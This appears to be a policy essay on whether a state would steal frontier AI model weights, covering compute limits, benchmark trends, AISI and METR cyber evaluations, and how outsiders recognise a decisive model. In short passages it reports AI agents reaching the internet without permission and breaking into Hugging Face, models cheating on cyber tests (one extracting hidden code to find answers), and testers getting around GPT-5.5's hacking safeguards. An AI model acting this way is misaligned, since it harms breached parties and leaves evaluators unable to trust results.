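Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that what AI can do in a laboratory turns quickly into power outside it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to benefit factories because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI only as fast as people can change how they work, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

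The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy because it spread machine-making skills across many industries, even though Germany led in newer fields such as chemicals. If he is right, a state that stole the world's best model would still need the engineers and firms to put it to use.

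Recent business surveys support this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

This is good evidence that a single model would not quickly transform an economy. It has less bearing on AI research, which happens inside a few companies that already use AI for most of their coding. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to be automated, because it is mostly digital and its results are often easy to measure. It is harder to say what a much better model would then do for a state. They concede that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

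Others think that a country's lead depends more on its chips than on any one model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while experiments took most of the rest. Stealing the weights would give a country the result of that research but no additional chips for developing the next model.

Better algorithms may also help a state less if it has fewer chips. In a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones. As an extreme case, they suppose that capability can never exceed the square of training compute, however good the algorithms are. A thief with a fifth of the developer's compute would then have a limit 25 times lower. They suggest that this might be too pessimistic about the thief's prospects, because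 researchers have had little incentive to look for algorithms that work well on fewer chips.

### What stolen weights deliver

Stolen weights let a thief use a model, but they contain little of the know-how needed to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how to protect this know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. One example is training a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. A state that stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

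According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so stealing a year's worth of know-how would help about as much as tripling the thief's chips. Aschenbrenner thought the American lead in know-how could become equivalent to having 10 to 100 times China's compute, or about two to four years of progress at that rate. The thief would still need enough chips, data and engineers to use what it had stolen.

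Weights reveal a model's architecture but little other know-how, according to Banerjee's informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?*. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could question the model about them. Research ability may be a more important exception. GPT-4 could not have worked out the methods behind its successor, but a model that does the work of AI researchers might rediscover much of the know-how that the thief failed to steal.

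Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. It is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable ideas take only a few sentences to explain. The 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could often get it through people. So know-how is a natural target for a state that spies quietly while it waits to steal the weights. Some of it will be out of date within weeks, but some may stay useful for years.

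Stolen weights also go out of date. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anybody can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. For ordinary tasks, a theft would therefore put a state about four months ahead of where it would be if it waited for a free model. Banerjee also thinks a thief could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the developer could offer it more cheaply. He sees more value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, such as one that makes research five times as fast.

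Such a model would help a thief even if the loop never became self-sustaining. Suppose a rival is two years behind and, after the theft, both sides do research five times as fast. The rival's two years of catch-up work would then take just under five months, assuming it has as many chips as the developer.

### The Agent-GPT-7 scenario

A scenario from an online debate about weight security shows how much depends on computing power. A developer's model, Agent-GPT-7, can automate 90 per cent of AI research tasks. Working at full speed, the developer can use it to train a significantly better Agent-GPT-8 in four months, then use that model to train Agent-GPT-9, which is basically superintelligent, in another four. A rival state steals the weights of Agent-GPT-7 but has a fifth of the developer's computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. Without the theft, it would have needed about 18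 months to build an equivalent of Agent-GPT-7.

The table extends the scenario to other amounts of computing power and to thefts of the later models. It shows the number of months until the rival has Agent-GPT-9 or an equivalent model, assuming each theft happens as soon as the stolen model exists. The developer, at full speed, has Agent-GPT-9 after eight months.

| Rival's computing power, compared with the developer's | No theft | Steals Agent-GPT-7 | Steals Agent-GPT-8 | Steals Agent-GPT-9 |
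|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 58 | 40 | 24 | 8 |
| Half | 34 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Equal | 26 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a fifth of the developer's computing power, the rival gains 18 months by stealing Agent-GPT-7 but still finishes 32 months after the developer. The theft erases the American lead, as Aschenbrenner feared, only if the rival has about as much computing power as the developer. He thought China might build more computing power than the United States, in which case a thief could even overtake the developer.

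Waiting is also more attractive to a rival with few chips. A rival with a fifth of the developer's computing power would wait only eight months to steal Agent-GPT-9, and would have it 32 months earlier than if it had stolen Agent-GPT-7 and trained the later models itself. But the developer would have Agent-GPT-9 first and could use it to find the intruder or press its advantage. A rival with equal computing power gains nothing by waiting, since it can build the later models as fast as the developer.

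If each step took one month instead of four, a rival that stole Agent-GPT-7 and had a fifth of the developer's computing power would finish only eight months behind, but it would have to steal the model much faster. Suppose the state needs three months to recognise the model and one more to copy it. It would get Agent-GPT-7 just as the developer finished Agent-GPT-8 if steps took four months, but two months after the developer finished Agent-GPT-9 if they took one. Four-month steps are closer to current practice because large training runs still take months, though developers could shorten the steps by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training.

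The scenario also assumes that a rival with a fifth of the computing power works at a fifth of the speed. In the standard equation that Ord describes, speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power λ, which reflects how much effort researchers waste by duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, nothing is wasted and the scenario's figure is right. If λ is 0.5, the rival works at about 45 per cent of the developer's speed and needs 18 months for both steps instead of 40. Chan and colleagues use an average estimate of 1.4, which would slow the rival to about a tenth of the developer's speed, but this estimate is questionable because Ord treats 1 as the maximum. The equation also counts only the computing power used to run automated researchers. Training and experiments need computing power too, so the rival's handicap could be larger.

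The rival might also catch up because the developer runs out of improvements to find. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a study by Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, includes the distance to the limits of software among the main quantities in its model. If those limits are close, the leader stops improving when it reaches them, and a slower thief later reaches much the same level.

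Uncertainty plays a large part in the original scenario. The developer expects each of its steps to take two to eight months, while the rival, which knows less, expects one to sixteen. Each side can therefore imagine the other finishing first. This fear is partly misplaced, because if the steps turn out to be short, they will be short for both. A rival with a fifth of the computing power and equally good methods can win only if the developer slows down greatly, for example by spending more than four-fifths of its computing power on safety.

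However, the developer cannot be sure about the rival's chips or methods, and the theft takes away most of its room for error. Suppose it plans for a rival that could build its own Agent-GPT-7 in 12 months and has found a way to complete each later step in five. Without a theft, that rival needs 22 months, which leaves the developer 14 months to spare for safety work or negotiation. After a theft, the rival needs only 10 months, which leaves the developer two. The theft could therefore push the developer into taking risks even if the rival was never going to catch up.

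### Models that are decisive for attack

A state that wanted a stolen model for cyberattacks would not need to train a successor, so a shortage of chips would hold it back much less. Chan and colleagues think AI could become far better than people in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general. They also think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and give cyberspace as an example. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in tasks where results are easy to check, including software. Attacks on software fit that description because it is easy to test whether an exploit works.

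Some of this ability already exists. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its own AI agents a set of hacking tests. The agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in fell far short of changing the balance of power, but it did not require agents capable of running an AI laboratory.

Military uses other than cyberattacks would probably come more slowly. A model might design a better missile, but a state would still have to test and manufacture it. Cyberattacks avoid most of that delay, although a long campaign against many targets would still need many chips.

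A stolen hacking model would quickly lose its value if defenders had the same model, as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing did. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in digital fields. The thief would gain most from a model whose developer had not yet shared it with defenders, and from targets that are slow to install security patches, which are likely to include water companies.

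A state with one way in would then have to choose between an early model that is good for hacking and a later one that can do AI research. Stealing the early model might end the access it needs to steal the later one. But a strong hacking model could help it break in again, giving it less reason to wait. The model might help less against its own developer, whose security staff would have it too.

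## How much recent model generations have differed

Nobody can directly measure whether a model would change the balance of power between states, but test results show how much each new model improves on earlier ones.

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used for their estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines nearly 40 tests into one score, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

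### Small and frequent records

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

A model may hold the lead only briefly because each improvement is small or because many companies are releasing models. GPT-4 probably led for so long partly because few companies could build such a model in 2023. The scores are better evidence of how large the improvements were. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At 15 points a year, 17 changes of lead in 28 months average about two points each.

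That is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval of about 151.5 to 158.4. The index can therefore show that one year's best models are better than the previous year's, but often not that a new record holder is better than the last one. The leading models were still close in late November 2026. TheZvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that they tied on a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis, unless Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ran at its most expensive setting.

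The only clear break in the index came in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of its four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up. The best fit used one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

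A training method set reasoning models such as o1 apart, and other companies soon had reasoning models too. Stealing o1's weights would have given a thief the world's best model for about three months, whereas a spy who learned the training method could have kept using it after that.

Progress since then has been fast but steady. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored thirteen months earlier, which is a rise of about 16 points a year. Even the cyber models of spring 2026 did not push the index far from its trend.

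### Claude Mythos Preview

If any model stood apart from its predecessors, it was probably Claude Mythos Preview, the model used in Project Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

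OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the network within weeks, by the end of April, and AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that GPT-5.5 finished one network in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version finished a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close. A model that succeeds half the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six, and six or more about three times in eight.

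AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI could not say how large the jump was because its tests had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

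Disclosures of software flaws also spiked after Mythos Preview launched, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The spike reflects effort as well as the model's ability, since the Glasswing partners were all searching for flaws.

For a thief, how soon GPT-5.5 arrived matters as much as the jump in capability. A state that wanted Mythos Preview in April could have targeted either of two developers by May. It could also have tried to use GPT-5.5 as a customer, because OpenAI sold the public a version with safeguards against its use for hacking. AISI's experts found a general way around those safeguards in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

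### From no successes to every attempt

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a route to the goal. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to complete and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra in speed and cost, with the median run falling from 42.6 hours and $429 to 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's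 hardened cyber range* (2026).

The same change of generation looks less dramatic in a test of many separate skills. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large gain, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

Zero Energy makes the gain look larger because a run counts only if the model reaches the final goal, so steady improvement at each step can sharply raise the completion rate. Suppose that a model must complete 32 steps in a row and can't recover from a failure. With a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, it finishes about 3 per cent of its runs. That rises to about 19 per cent with a 95 per cent chance at each step, and 72 per cent with a 99 per cent chance.

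An index that rises smoothly is limited evidence that no model will be decisive. A state wants a model that can complete a whole operation, and that ability could appear within one generation while the average of 40 tests rises by only a few points. Hacking also has a small weight in the average, so a jump in that skill alone would barely raise it.

The Zero Energy result overstates what the models could do to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, and no human defenders were watching. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. The error matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if Sol had the same advantage. AISI also found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber tests, and that raising the limit on computing power changed how fast progress appeared to be.

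AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A state trying to predict the right year to steal a hacking model would have had to forecast progress more accurately than the people who designed the tests.

### How far behind the followers are

The weights of a model that leads for only seven weeks can stay useful to a thief for longer. When Google overtakes OpenAI, a Chinese agency that holds OpenAI's weights still has a better model than Chinese developers can build. The stolen weights lose their value once those developers, or the makers of open-weight models that anyone can download, reach the same level.

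Every model that has led the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Other estimates cover particular open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and later compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with older American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the hacking ability of both Chinese models. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index.

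| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, general ability | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| DeepSeek, quoted in Transformer | DeepSeek V4, general ability | 3 to 6 |
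| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Recent open-weight models, general ability | 2 to 3.5 |

The four-month estimate that Chan and colleagues cite falls within this range. DeepSeek's figure for itself is smaller than CAISI's, as one would expect when a company judges its own product. The gap also depends on the kind of test. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on separate hacking skills but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Followers seem to take longer to catch up on sustained work, which is probably what a state would most want from a stolen model.

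AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so followers have been getting closer. But it warned that its comparison did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, British officials think open-weight models could match the Zero Energy result in 2027, 4 to 16 months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

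If Chinese companies have distilled American models on the scale that a US advisory alleged in September 2026, how quickly they follow American companies may depend partly on those models.

### One late theft or several

If progress is steady and a rival's own models are seven months behind, stealing the newest model gives the rival a model seven months ahead of what its own developers can build. After seven months, those developers will have caught up with the stolen model. The rival never passes the company it stole from, which has the same model and will soon have a better one.

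Averaged over two years, a single theft puts the rival about one month ahead of its own developers. Stealing the newest model every seven months puts it 3.5 months ahead on average, and stealing a new record-setting model every seven weeks puts it about 6.2 months ahead.

A thief that steals regularly also doesn't have to recognise a decisive model, because it takes whatever is newest. A state that needed three months to recognise a decisive model and one month to copy it would start only three months ahead of its own developers. Its lead would be smaller and end sooner, so the total benefit would be about 18 per cent of that from an immediate theft.

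Steady progress therefore favours several thefts, if the thief can keep its access. If 40 per cent of footholds survive each year, as the BRICKSTORM cases suggest, a state that stole a model every seven months would complete 2.4 thefts on average before losing access. If each theft left only a 10 per cent chance of keeping access, the average would fall to 1.1, and the state would effectively be choosing the date of a single theft.

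An attacker who can steal only once benefits from waiting only if a seven-month advantage becomes more valuable over time. That value must grow by more than about 23 per cent a year to offset decay and discounting at the rates assumed earlier.

Whether the advantage from a seven-month lead grows over time depends on the scale used to measure it. On Epoch's index, progress since 2024 has been close to linear, so seven months is always worth about nine points and the state gains nothing by waiting. AISI's task lengths double every 4.7 months, so the advantage measured in hours of expert work grows nearly sixfold a year, and the state should keep waiting for as long as that continues. Neither scale measures military or economic power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, a state's actual advantage should grow much more slowly than task length.

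A model that followers took unusually long to match would change this calculation. The widest gap Epoch found between American and Chinese models was 14 months, twice the average. A theft with a 14-month advantage would be worth about four times as much as one with the average 7-month advantage, because the advantage starts twice as large and lasts twice as long.

If an ordinary theft is worth the same next year as this year, and a theft will almost certainly end the state's access, the rule for two generations gives the odds at which waiting is worthwhile. If unused access has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, the state should wait when it sees more than about a 13 per cent chance that next year's model will have such an advantage. If the access has only an even chance of surviving, the threshold rises to about 60 per cent. A state with durable access could therefore reasonably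 wait for a fairly small chance of such an advantage, even though most past records were tiny.

The public record also omits models that companies have built but not released, and estimates of how far followers lag start from release dates. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief who takes it as soon as training ends gains ten months instead of seven, which about doubles the total benefit.

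Unreleased models may also be improving faster than the public ones. Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do alone, found in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and got a higher estimate than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than METR would like. A break in the trend inside a company would not show in public scores until the company released the model.

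## What outsiders and developers can know about a new model

A waiting state has to learn that a new model exists and then decide whether stealing it is worth using its one good chance at theft. Outsiders can often find out about a new model within weeks. Judging whether it is worth stealing is much harder, and in 2026 even the developers could not always tell.

### Signs visible from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide, and a foreign government can use their size and power supply to estimate roughly how much computing power a company has, and from that when it could train a larger model. The government cannot easily tell whether the chips are training that model, running experiments or serving customers. Chips also explain only part of a model's ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview attributes the gains the company could explain to particular advances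 by its researchers, which an outsider could not have detected by counting chips.

In 1942, Flyorov inferred from a gap in the physics journals that a secret bomb project existed. Leading AI developers already keep many of their methods secret, so a similar gap would be harder to notice. Anthropic did not publish the details of its researchers' advances, though it told outside reviewers more. Hiring is also a poor guide. A company close to automating its research might hire quickly to exploit its lead, or stop hiring because it needed fewer people.

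Independent testers provide the best public evidence of what a model can do, but most can start only when the developer gives them access. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes the result only once the model is public. METR also skips some models, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still had no result after its update of 8 May 2026.

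A state can also use past test results to forecast when a capability will arrive, but these forecasts have been poor. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A state that wanted a model able to handle hacking tasks eight times as long as today's, which takes three doublings, would have expected to wait 24 months on the first estimate and about 14 on the second.

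People with access to the company's internal work learn about a new model first, whether they are employees, contractors or intruders. Some have used that access to steal. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recounts that US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2024 with taking AI trade secrets. Developers also let some customers, partners and government testers try a model before its release, so more people know about it well before the public does.

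### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic published unusually exact dates for Mythos Preview. It opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic held this review, its first of the kind, because early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable.

The public learned of the model on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in public view. In the draft, Anthropic said that it had finished training the model and that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A spokesperson then confirmed that the company was testing a model it considered "a step change" and that a few customers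 already had access. Some outsiders may have found the draft before Fortune did.

The report lowered the share prices of cybersecurity firms, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April and restricted access to the Project Glasswing partners. It also briefed the government, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026).

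A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on 7 April, the first day of its restricted release, and kept using it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The group did not use the model for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

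These people could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not have its weights. A state with the same access could have tested the model on the day of the announcement and decided whether to try to steal the weights.

AISI had published its own results by 14 April, when the programmer Willison (2026) linked to them on his blog as support for Anthropic's claims. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. It also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles; before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

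METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, gave the first careful public estimate of how far the model stood out from the trend. It combined about fifteen cyber tests and found that the version released in April was about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The improvement was clear in building exploits but much less so in finding flaws.

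Epoch AI also explained that some people had thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at tests of the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version was much stronger at building exploits. A thief who stole an early version would have missed much of the improvement that made the model valuable.

Two days before Epoch AI published, Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.

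The dates for Mythos Preview give a rough idea of how long it might take to recognise a decisive model, though it was not one itself. The table counts the recognition lag from 24 February and assumes a theft takes 30 days from the decision to steal.

| What the state waits for | Date in 2026 | Recognition lag | Date the state has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use by staff, which only an insider or intruder can see | 24 February | 0 days | 26 March |
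| The leaked draft | 26 March | 30 days | 25 April |
| The announcement | 7 April | 42 days | 7 May |
| AISI's results | By 14 April | 49 days | 14 May |
| METR's measurement | 8 May | 73 days | 7 June |
| Epoch AI's comparison | 11 June | 107 days | 11 July |

A state that waited for METR would have had the weights two days before Anthropic released the successor, or a month after that release if it had waited for Epoch AI.

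The state could save time by acting on weaker evidence. In the invented example from the history of espionage, a model the state's analysts picked had a 31 per cent chance of being decisive. If a second, independent source of the same quality agrees, the chance rises to 64 per cent, and a third such source raises it to 88 per cent.

The leaked draft, the spokesperson's statement and the system card all came from Anthropic, so they would not count as three separate sources. AISI's results were the first public evidence from a tester outside the company, and a state would have had to wait 19 days after the leak for them. That seems a short wait if the theft would use up the state's only way in.

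### What the developers did not know

Anthropic knew within weeks that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking. The company was much less sure whether the model could speed up AI research, the ability that might start an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI research ability. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its contribution roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The company once used a set of automated research tasks as evidence that its models fell below the threshold, but by early 2026 the models did too well on those tasks for the results to support that conclusion.

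Anthropic's other evidence was hard to interpret. On its version of the Epoch index, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on when staff judged the faster period to have begun, and few of the tests were hard enough to measure the model's ability precisely. In a survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would have been lower if it had discussed the question with the respondents.

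Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers considered the model a significant improvement but said that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The decision rested mainly on the judgment of one official, who had talked to employees and watched how they used the model.

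More tests would not have solved the main problem, which is that a model's effect on research appears in the models people build with its help. In April, nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to later models. The apparent acceleration on Anthropic's index came from the work that had gone into Mythos Preview, so it could at most reflect the influence of earlier models. Mythos 5 came 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. If that interval is typical, a developer would need at least three or four months to see a model's effect on its successor, and would then have to separate that effect from the effects of extra chips and human ideas.

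OpenAI and METR had similar trouble in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, a range that Mythos Preview was the first model to reach.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

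METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts the model below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Both conclusions are probably right, since most new models stay near the trend. But a judgment that relies on the trend is least reliable for a model that breaks it, as a decisive model might. A very large jump would probably still be detectable. The Decoder quotes METR's view that its tasks "could still distinguish a much more capable model" from the best public ones, although METR could not measure the difference precisely.

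A developer can be unsure even about a model's hacking ability, for which tests are easier to design. OpenAI at first said only that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold, and confirmed the following month that the model had.

### What an intruder could learn first

An intruder who could read Anthropic's internal messages in February 2026 would probably have known about Mythos Preview a month before the public did. The 24-hour review would have been a strong clue, because the company had never thought one necessary before. The intruder might also have learned how Anthropic's researchers achieved the improvement, which the public still doesn't know.

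The Cipher Brief's article, written before the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, warned that Chinese hackers who targeted internal models might know more about advanced American AI than US national security leaders did. Anthropic briefed the government on Mythos Preview, but the warning still applies to any model that a developer tells nobody about.

An intruder with inside access also sees misleading information. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company checked, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. An intruder who read the claims in March, before anybody had checked them, might have concluded that automated research had begun and given up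 access they had carefully kept for years to steal the wrong model.

A recruited employee could have avoided some of this by asking colleagues what they thought of the claims. Anthropic's final judgment also depended on conversations and daily observation, so an insider would have been a better source than the company's files. But even a well-placed insider could not have told a foreign government in March what Anthropic did not know.

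### Models that developers keep to themselves

An outsider's recognition lag grows if a developer uses its best model internally for longer before announcing it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and without the leak most outsiders would have known nothing about the model until the announcement. Anthropic published a system card because it thought the findings important to document, though it had never before done so for a model it was not making generally available. A developer that wanted to protect its lead could say nothing, and the public lag would then have no obvious limit.

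METR publishes its measurements only for public models, so they would not help outsiders assess an unreleased one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the public needs more evidence about AI development inside companies, including how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities there. METR offers to work with developers to produce that evidence.

The longer a developer waits to release a model, the more an intruder gains compared with an outsider. Suppose again that a rival's own developers are seven months behind public releases and that the American developer uses its model internally for three months before release. If a theft takes one month, an intruder who starts as soon as the model exists gets a head start of nine months, while an outsider who learns of the model at release gets six. The intruder's head start is both larger and longer-lasting,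 so its total gain is 2.25 times the outsider's. If the developer keeps the model internal for six months, the intruder gains four times as much as the outsider.

Developers also have the strongest reason to hold back the models that a state would most like to steal. A model that greatly speeds up research is more valuable to its developer as a private tool than a chatbot would be, and releasing it would help competitors. A state without inside access is therefore likely to recognise research automation later than almost any other important capability.

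### Which models a state could recognise in time

A state could plan to wait for a model that is decisive for hacking. The trend in public tests gives a rough warning, and independent testers can confirm a large jump within a week or two of a model's release. A state with access to the model can run its own tests sooner.

But defenders get the news at the same time, and Anthropic gave some of them the model. If a state had set out to steal Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and succeeded a month later, the first Glasswing partners would have had that month to find and fix flaws in their own software. By 2 June Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). An intruder who stole the model in late February could have used it for weeks before the programme was announced, though only in its weaker early form. Waiting for a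 hacking model therefore works best for a state that already has someone inside the developer.

People inside the company might suspect early that a model can automate AI research, but they could prove it only after months of use. A state that waited for proof would miss the first such model, but it could then steal the newest one instead. In the Agent-GPT-7 scenario, a rival with few chips finished 16 months sooner by stealing the second model instead of the first.

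The state would still have to keep its access while it waited. If 40 per cent of footholds survive each year, as in the uncorrected BRICKSTORM estimate, about 77 per cent would survive the 105 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and the release of Mythos 5. If 90 per cent survive each year, 97 per cent would last that long. A fast feedback loop is the greater danger for the state. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, a state that needed 107 days to be sure it was happening might find out when it was nearly over and the developer's newest models were guarding the weights.

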